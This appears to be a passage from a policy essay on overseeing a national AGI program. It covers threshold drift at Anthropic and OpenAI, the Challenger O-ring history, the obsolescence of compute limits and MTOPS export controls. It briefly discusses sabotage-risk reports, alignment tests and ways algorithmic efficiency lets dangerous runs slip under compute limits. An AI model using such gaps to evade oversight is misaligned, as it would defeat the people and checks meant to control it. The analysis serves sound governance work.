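The leaders will also change. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet study delegation to an executive whose party may lose power. They find that the best rule limits the executive's choices both above and below, and allows only a single fixed policy if bias or political risk is large enough. The mixed design has no lower limit, so a president who opposed the program could tighten its thresholds until no useful work was possible. Supporters of the mixed design can reply that a president could probably find another way to stop the program, and that a needless halt is usually easier to reverse than a disaster.

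### Deadlock and blurred responsibility

Critics object that dividing the powers makes it hard to know whom to blame. After a blackout, members of Congress could say they had trusted the board, the board could say the project had given it misleading evidence, and the project's leaders could say their model was below the threshold. When NASA's administrator overruled two senior officials and launched Discovery in 2006, at least everyone knew who had made the decision.

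The law can reduce this problem by assigning each decision to one named person or body and requiring them to record their reasons. The mixed design also leaves the leaders responsible for continuing, because they can halt work at any time. They cannot claim that a 5% threshold forced them to keep training a model they believed was dangerous at 3%. But leaders who expect the board to catch every problem may look less carefully themselves, and record-keeping rules cannot fully prevent that.

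The other objection is that three bodies that must cooperate may fail to decide anything. For example, a safety case might need the approval of four of five board members, and two might refuse. Congress might be too divided to change a ceiling that everyone considers outdated. If the law does not provide for a deadlock, the project might continue by default.

Supporters answer that work should stop unless the responsible body agrees to let it continue. A deadlock would then halt the project, which gives its leaders, who want to continue, a reason to provide the evidence that would resolve it. Tanner cites the economist Tymofiy Mylovanov's result that a veto combined with a suitable default can work as well as the best delegation rule, but adds that this may fail when Congress does not know how biased the leaders are.

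A very harsh default can weaken the board. Suppose the board thinks the right threshold is 0.5 and the leaders ask for 0.7. If refusing would shut down the whole program, which is like a threshold of 0, the board will accept 0.7 because it is closer to 0.5 than 0 is. But if refusing leaves an existing threshold of 0.4 in place, the board will reject anything above 0.6. The default should therefore be to keep the old threshold. Work then stops on any model that has crossed it and continues on weaker models.

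Even this limited halt has drawbacks. Any two members of the five-member board can halt the most advanced model, for good reasons or bad. Thieves can still steal the trained model while no one is working on it, and a rival might catch up. In the earlier example, where a less careful rival had a 2% chance of reaching AGI first, a three-month pause cut the total risk from 1% to about 0.7% because the project spent it improving security. If the board argues for those three months and nobody improves security, the total instead rises to about 1.2%. A law that halts work during a deadlock should therefore also require the project to keep the model locked down, continue its security work and bring a revised safety case to the board by a fixed date.

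## Whether builders' thresholds rise as capabilities approach them

The main reason to bar a program's leaders from loosening a threshold is the expectation that they will do so when a model approaches it. The best evidence on whether builders do this comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which published thresholds for their own models in 2023 and have both rewritten them since, as those models became far more capable. Some of the changes look like upward drift in the thresholds, while others look like ordinary learning. On several occasions the companies were also more cautious than their rules clearly required.

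### How a threshold can drift

Stopping gets harder for a program as it nears its goal. With four years left, a program can lose three months and make up much of the time by reordering its work. One month before a promised demonstration, it can't make up that time, and a rival may also be close to the goal by then. The danger is at least as great as before, but the program has to give up much more to respect the threshold.

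Results near a threshold are often ambiguous, and people who want a pass look harder for flaws in a test after a fail. Suppose the model in the utility example has a true success rate of 8%, testers give it 50 attempts, and a score of 5% or less counts as a pass. The model has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. Now suppose that after every fail the staff find a flaw in the test and run a corrected version, up to four tests in all. The chance of at least one pass rises to about 64%, even if each correction is justified.

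Small increases can also add up to a large one. An official who would never raise a threshold from 5% to 30% might accept 6%, since 5% was a rough estimate. Ten such increases, each by a fifth, would take the threshold to 31%.

The penalty for crossing a threshold can itself cause thresholds to drift, because it gives the people who would face it an incentive not to declare a crossing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI policy research group GovAI, report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, since reaching higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

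### The O-rings on Challenger

The best-known study of this kind of drift concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

The original design did not allow hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned about 0.05 inches into one of them. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, ran tests and found that a ring could still seal with nearly twice that damage. They decided that erosion within this limit was an acceptable risk. In January 1985, gas got past a primary ring. That April, it burned through another primary ring and damaged the backup behind it. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, but the manager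 of the booster program waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

On the evening before that launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA officials challenged the evidence, which looked mixed because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The engineers later said they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when normally the contractor had to prove it safe. A presidential commission afterwards looked at all the earlier flights, including those with no damage, and found that the rings had been damaged on all four flights below 66°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

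The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, managers mostly followed the rules. At each review they accepted slightly more damage than at the last, based on real engineering analysis, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. If she is right, replacing a few reckless managers would not have prevented the accident. The commission put more weight on flawed communication and pressure to keep to the flight schedule.

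An AI program could make the same mistake. If a model scores just above its threshold, gets a waiver and causes no harm, the threshold will look too strict, even though that outcome proves as little as Discovery's safe return did in 2006.

### Anthropic's revisions from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, linked capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, came to include tighter security and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

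In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and it wrote in its log of policy updates that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Those omissions support its concern about rushed work, although better staffing might have solved the problem without longer intervals.

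The same revision dropped a fixed safety buffer, which had required tests that would give warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up away from a threshold. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. That is a good reason to distrust the sixfold figure, but people who cannot tell how far away a danger is would normally keep a larger distance, so it is a poor reason to have no minimum.

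Anthropic also changed what happens when a model can copy itself and operate on its own. That ability had automatically triggered ASL-3, but under the revised policy it led to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The company said it had chosen the original capability level as a stopgap while it worked out the threats, and no longer thought that level dangerous enough to require ASL-3. The change may well reflect learning, because the first threshold was partly a guess. But the company cited no experiment or incident in its changelog as the reason.

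Other changes made the policy stricter. The October 2024 version added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI research, and in March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic made the next change on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated its ASL-3 security standard for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4. The change narrowed the range of attackers that the standard had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded every insider working for a state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

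Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to it. That claim is specific enough for an outside expert to check. But whatever its reasons, a company that changes a standard days before having to meet it will look as though it could not meet the old one.

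### Old and new wording for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI that helps people develop new chemical or biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can see the effect clearly only by comparing the current text with the February wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | Current wording |
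|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team need not recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| How much harm the weapon could do | Far more than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19, or more |

The first change loosens the threshold. A model that halved the time a weapons team needed, but still left it dependent on a leading specialist, could cross the old threshold and not the new one. The second change tightens it, because a model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 could cross only the new one.

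Whether the new wording loosened the threshold overall depends on whether AI can substantially help experts before it can replace them. That order seems likely, and it would usually make the new wording take effect later than the old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries that the new definition ignores other ways a model could help.

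### The threshold for automating AI research

The strongest evidence of drift concerns AI that does AI research. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for this capability. A model reached "AI R&D-4" if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company had to write an "affirmative case", much like a safety case, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

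On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one.

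Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. The one remaining threshold was a model that could "compress" two years of AI progress into one, which Williams and Freund identify as the old AI R&D-5. The company also dropped its promise of an affirmative case, although it now recommended that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at this threshold.

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Version 3.0 also removed this general commitment and made protection against theft by hackers working for leading states a recommendation for the whole industry.

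Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring its policy: its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, US politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the safeguards for its highest levels impossible to achieve. It could have kept the levels and defined the safeguards weakly enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the safeguards' purpose. It preferred to restructure the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

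None of these reasons is evidence that a model at AI R&D-4 is less dangerous than Anthropic had thought, so the change counts as upward drift, even if it was wise. Outsiders had not confirmed that the risk was low, either. Anthropic published its first risk report alongside version 3.0, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

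Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy negatively but came to see it more positively. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new requirement to publish risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, but they note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

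#### From February to the declaration in November

Readers soon pointed out that the new threshold, compressing two years of progress into one, could mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of each researcher. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change a clarification.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work about four to nine times as fast. Training compute would keep growing at the same rate, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so in her simple model the labor speedup is the square of the software speedup. She thinks sustaining the pace may require about ten times the labor, because the easiest discoveries come first. A threshold at doubled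 productivity would therefore have been much lower than one at doubled progress. Still, the February text referred to AI progress, which supports Anthropic's reading.

In July, the company also decided that it would not count as a crossing if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because the threshold was meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. The current text requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in total, so doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

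The company soon came very close to that level. It put the acceleration below a factor of two in the public version of its August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart.

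METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. The public wording was therefore defensible, but it was also the more favorable way to describe a result of almost exactly two.

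The company then did the opposite. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus for its planned share sale. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, without waiting for proof from its current models. Cotra had argued four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed it.

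A company determined to avoid this finding could have waited for more data. But by November the finding had much lighter consequences. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, close monitoring of AI development, tests of the models' behavior, and published reports with outside review, but it does not generally require the company to stop. Anthropic had argued that burdensome consequences discouraged companies from declaring a threshold crossed, and its own declaration fits that argument.

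Anthropic declared that it had met the higher threshold nine months after saying that AI R&D-4 was hard to rule out. Nobody has shown that a model had crossed AI R&D-4 by February, but if one had, or did soon afterwards, the February change delayed a declaration by most of a year.

### OpenAI and the competitor clauses

OpenAI revised its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked models' ability to persuade people and to help with cyberattacks and weapons. In 2024, OpenAI rated the persuasive ability of its models GPT-4o and o1 as a "medium" risk. A "high" rating would have blocked their release unless safeguards brought the risk down.

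The 2025 version stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, and keep the framework for severe harms that are hard to reverse. Models had already moved up one level on the persuasion scale, so although it is reasonable to think persuasion belongs elsewhere, removing it meant that no later model could be rated at the next level.

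OpenAI also added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

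Williams and Freund trace how a clause of this kind, present in Anthropic's policy from the beginning, widened over time. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under both versions, Anthropic started with strong safeguards that it could lower if others did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts with more modest safeguards and promises to go further if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

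The argument for these clauses is that a careful company's pause may only give careless ones the lead. The danger is that two companies can loosen their rules in response to each other. Suppose both stop at a success rate of 5% on the utility test, and each may move to 10% if the other does. If the first company receives a mistaken report that the second has moved, it goes to 10% and the second follows. The second company's move then meets the condition that the first wrongly thought had already been met.

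Clauses about competitors can also raise standards. If all the competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection, and to delay its own models until it does. It also promises to try hard to copy any major safety improvement by a competitor that it could make at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay anything for it. The company concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether these promises apply.

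### Times when the companies were cautious

Companies have also interpreted ambiguous results against their own interests several times, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their thresholds were drifting upward. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence.

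Anthropic says the growing difficulty of judging risk contributed to its decision. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and more powerful models had appeared by the time slower laboratory studies were complete. In such cases, Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty.

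Anthropic writes that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, but might not be able to do the same for higher levels. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to models that might not have needed them, and withdrew its promise of more expensive ones before it had to keep it. Cost explains this pattern better than consistent caution or consistent self-interest does.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are harder to explain this way. In August, it said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and partially paused internal activity. The framework requires safeguards at that level even while a model is in development, so the company chose the stricter interpretation of an ambiguous result even though this restricted its own work.

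In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The decision shows that a builder can enforce an expensive rule against itself, but halting training with no replacement in sight would be a harder test. OpenAI was withholding a finished model, and it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November.

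Anthropic came closer to that test in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Supporters of leadership control can cite the delay as restraint that no threshold required, but for the same reason, nothing in the policy requires his successor to repeat it.

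### Telling drift from learning

Some of the main revisions changed a threshold or how it was tested, some changed only the consequence of crossing it, and others clarified what terms meant.

| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthens the test interval and drops the sixfold buffer | Loosening |
| October 2024 | Anthropic ends the automatic link between self-copying and ASL-3 | Looser consequence |
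| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for speeding up AI research | Tightening |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs | Tightening |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Loosening |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Looser consequence |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser consequence |
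| February 2026 | Anthropic removes AI R&D-4 | Loosening |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes the implied pause | Looser consequence |
| April 2026 | Anthropic defines "doubling" as doubling AI progress | Clarification |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords the novel-weapons threshold | Looser on help, tighter on harm |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rules out a crossing when progress is steady or slowing | Clarification that narrows the threshold |

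Of the nine changes that went clearly in one direction, seven loosened the policies. If each change had been equally likely to loosen or tighten them, seven or more would have loosened them about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence of a bias, especially because several of the changes came in the same document. The companies could also have loosened their policies because they learned more, if they had deliberately set their first thresholds too low, as people often do when they know little.

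The reasons for a change are more informative than the count. If a company has learned that a capability is less dangerous than it thought, it can point to what it learned, such as an experiment or a better account of how an attack would work. Anthropic's argument about insiders is an example. But Anthropic's reasons for removing the implied pause concern competitors, politics and cost, and would apply even if the models were as dangerous as it had feared.

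The timing of a threshold change matters because people can find a good argument for almost any change they need. A project that loosens a threshold two weeks after admitting that it can barely rule out a crossing has much more to explain than one that does so two years before any model is near, when it gains little from the change. But real evidence also tends to arrive late, since nobody can study a dangerous ability closely until some model almost has it. A rule against late changes would therefore block some correct ones.

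One practical way to test a threshold change is to keep measuring against the old threshold for a while after introducing the new one. If Anthropic had continued to report whether its models crossed AI R&D-4, readers could have seen what the February change allowed. A builder that has learned the old level was harmless has little reason to object, because the results would support the change.

Mowshowitz expects that if a company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if their rules don't cover it. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because nobody would dare write a strict rule that could never be relaxed. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and he wants companies to accept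 some real disadvantages from rules they now think are mistaken.

### Would a government program behave the same way?

A single national project would have no domestic competitors, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its implied pause and OpenAI's reason for its competitor clause. But the project would still face rushed tests, immature measurements and badly worded definitions, which account for about half of the changes in the table.

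A government could also use safeguards that a company cannot. RAND, a research organization cited by Anthropic, judged that protecting models against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A government program could call on that community directly. If companies loosen their rules mainly when compliance becomes too expensive, a builder with more resources should reach that point later.

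However, a state may race another state, and its competitor clause would probably be harder to apply safely than a company's. AI companies can test each other's released models and hire each other's former staff. The United States and China would have to judge each other's secret programs from intelligence reports. If each loosened its thresholds whenever it believed the other had, a false report could start the same cycle of loosening as between two companies, with no public announcement to correct it.

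The Challenger disaster is the most direct evidence that government programs drift even without the usual commercial pressure. NASA could not go bankrupt and had no investors who could sell its shares, though the shuttle did compete with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite launches. Much of the pressure came from NASA's own promises. It flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990.

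Secrecy would make drift in a government program harder to see. Much of the record above exists only because the companies published their policies. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists both thresholds the company had recently reworded, and readers noticed the ambiguity that it resolved in April. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

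Anthropic made its November 10 declaration in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. US law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate. A government program has no investors, but Congress could create a similar incentive by requiring the program to tell the defense committees when it expects to cross a threshold, with penalties for officials who knowingly mislead them.

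Anthropic's declaration was easier to make partly because the consequence was mild, and the government program would still lack that advantage. If crossing a threshold halted work, the program's director would have a strong reason not to find a crossing, as in the position Anthropic described before February 2026. Lighter duties at an alert threshold would make the first warning easy to give. Someone would still have to make the later finding that halts work, and the director would be a poor choice for that.

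## How fast fixed thresholds go out of date

If the program's leaders cannot loosen a threshold, it may stay for years where Congress or a board first set it. If ordinary, harmless systems grow past it, the threshold becomes too strict, and the program keeps stopping for reviews that find nothing. It can also become too loose if better methods let the program build a dangerous system that stays below it. Staff will complain about a limit that is too strict, but they may not notice one that is too loose, because a model under the limit triggers no review.

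### How better algorithms get under a compute limit

Compute thresholds are especially likely to become too loose, because researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older estimate of threefold. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations in the year a law passes, then n years later it takes 10^26 / 6^n at the faster rate, or 10^26 / 3^n at the slower one.

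| Years after the law passes | Operations needed, at sixfold a year | Operations needed, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, a training run that once filled the program's whole data center for 90 days would take about ten hours three years later. A small team could run it between other jobs without coming near the legal limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold estimate, that would cut the cost of a $100 million run to about $210,000 over three years. These rates describe general progress, and the cost of developing a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

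Recent models suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high to pick out the most capable systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this count includes post-training. The company's largest models may still have used more.

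A law that halted a government program at 10^26 operations would therefore have let it build most of these models without review. The threshold looked much safer in October 2023, when President Biden put it in his executive order and no publicly known model had reached it. Under the state laws that now use this threshold, the same Claude models would not count as frontier models, though Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained at least one model above it.

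Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a compute threshold can still serve as the first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommend, but not as the only test.

Congress could write a yearly cut in the limit into the law, but this would keep the limit current only if the cut matched the rate at which efficiency improves. If the law cut the limit sixfold every year and efficiency improved only threefold, the limit would be eight times too strict after three years, and if the two rates were reversed, it would be eight times too loose. The rate of improvement may also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, which it attributes to reasoning models.

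Another option is to replace compute with a measure that reflects better algorithms. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better pretraining methods lower the loss, so developers could not use them to evade the limit. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a power utility.

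### The export limit on fast computers

A legal limit on computing power has already failed in both ways in the United States. During the 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell powerful computers to certain countries, because the machines could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. The government set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the export limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. From January 1996, it depended on the buyer. Exporters needed a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 to civilian ones, in about 50 countries that worried the US government, including China, Russia and India.

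A Russian nuclear weapons center then evaded the license rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, and a Chinese military research institute obtained a Sun Microsystems computer it was not supposed to have. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* describes the resulting push in Congress for stricter rules, which became part of the defense act for fiscal year 1998.

The act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, made exporters notify the government before selling those countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. If any of five senior officials objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national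 security. The new figure then took effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

The Congressional Record (2000) prints a letter in which the computer makers' trade association complained about six-month waits for products that changed every three months. The association also told senators that it expected to include their votes on the issue in its guide to the industry's supporters. Senator Fred Thompson objected that until about a year earlier, Congress had taken 18 to 24 months over such reviews. He wanted the auditors at GAO to examine each increase before it took effect. The House had already voted 415 to 8 to cut the wait to 60 days, and the cut became law in October 2000.

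In any case, the wait applied only to the level at which exporters had to give notice. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that President Clinton did not have to wait when he raised the level for licenses to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, but the matching increase in the notice level was delayed until February 2001.

### Updating or lobbying?

Some of the increases were clearly necessary. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the original limit of 2,000 would have covered ordinary office machines. A rough way to judge the increases is to compare them with what the civilian limit would have reached by doubling every 18 months from 1996, a common rule of thumb at the time for the growth of computing power.

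| Announced or in force | License limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China (MTOPS) | 7,000 MTOPS, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 35,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 46,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 58,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 71,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 112,000 |

By this measure, the 1999 and 2000 increases were overdue, and a government free of lobbying might have made them sooner. The January 2001 increase roughly caught up with the technology, and the 2002 increase went about 70% beyond it.

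The 2002 increase also had the weakest justification. It began with an August 2001 letter from a coalition of computer exporters. President Bush's report to Congress predicted that 190,000-MTOPS servers would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies as suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making them. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. The market was also small, with Commerce receiving only 16 license applications for computers at or above the old limit in 2001 and approving 15.

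The administration's better argument was that buyers could get around the limit by linking smaller computers together. By 2000, engineers had built clusters of ordinary, unrestricted machines that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the license limit. The limit had become too loose for clusters while it was becoming too strict for single machines. GAO replied that clusters were hard to operate, citing a Pentagon analysis that they did not match a single powerful computer. But the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, adopted the same 190,000 MTOPS level in December 2002, according to a Commerce Department page titled *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). That suggests the increase came too early but had some basis.

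Even an increase that matched the market perfectly could have set the limit too high for safety, because a weapons calculation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 still needed 10,000 in 2002. In 2001, the US nuclear weapons agency concluded that computers at or above that speed would significantly help China's weapons designers. The Pentagon could meet 98% of its military computing needs with machines at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had based the new limit on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses.

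That reasoning makes some sense for exports, since refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. It would be much more dangerous inside an AGI program. If a rival builds a model that can black out a region, thieves could still do just as much harm with the program's own model.

GAO criticized the reports behind the increases of 2000 and 2002 for neglecting military uses and national security, which the act required them to cover. The increases took effect anyway. The act gave Congress advance notice and an independent audit, but a change could go ahead even if the auditors objected or a required analysis was missing. To prevent this, a similar law for an AGI program would need to keep a new threshold from taking effect until the required analysis was complete.

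### Ten years to change the unit

The MTOPS metric also went out of date. In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called it a poor basis for export limits. Five years later, GAO reported that government experts and industry representatives considered it "outdated and invalid", partly because it did not account for clusters or new chip designs. But Congress had written MTOPS into the 1998 act, and Commerce said in 2002 that replacing the metric would require a new statute.

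In February 2006, President Bush replaced the old unit anyway by notifying Congress under the old statute. He set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, a unit that counted trillions of high-precision additions and multiplications per second and gave extra weight to one type of specialized supercomputer. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that his report justifying the change was incomplete on all three required subjects. Since 2002, Commerce had attached extensive conditions to the licenses for 29 computers, and under the new limit exporters could send all but one of them to countries such as China without a license. The Pentagon answered that military uses were too numerous, and computers changed too quickly, for anyone to analyze every use.

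The change of unit may well have been an improvement, but it made the new limit hard to compare with the old one. A project that wanted a looser threshold could change the test to make the loosening hard to detect. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing a metric as well as updating its value, and the export case supports that advice. The project could report both the old and new measures for a while, as it could after rewording a threshold, to show whether the change had loosened the limit.

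### Do capability thresholds last longer?

A capability threshold follows the danger more closely than a compute limit does, because it still applies when training becomes more efficient. A model that breaks into the replica network in 5% of attempts has reached the threshold, whether its training took 10^26 operations or a hundredth of that.

Its tests wear out, however. According to Ho and colleagues, most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which means that the best models all score close to the maximum and the test can no longer tell them apart. They model a score as an S-shaped curve:

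score = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(C - D))).

Here C is the model's general capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores rise once models become good enough. Scores hardly move while a test is much too hard, climb quickly in the middle, and then flatten near 100%.

The curve also shows how little warning an alert threshold might give. Suppose capability grows steadily and the best models take a year to go from 5% to 95% on the utility test. By the formula, they would take only a little over three months to go from 1%, where staff must report, to 5%, where work stops. A program that tested its models every quarter might not see the first warning until nearly all of that time had passed. Six months after reaching 5%, the models would be at 50%.

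A saturated test can still show that a model is above 5%, but not how far above, so it can't help a board decide whether new security measures are strong enough for that model. Saturation causes a different problem when a test is only a proxy for the real danger. Once Anthropic's models passed its quick biology tests, for example, those tests could no longer show that the risk was low.

Harder tests take time and skilled people to build, and models may improve faster than testers can replace outdated tests. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

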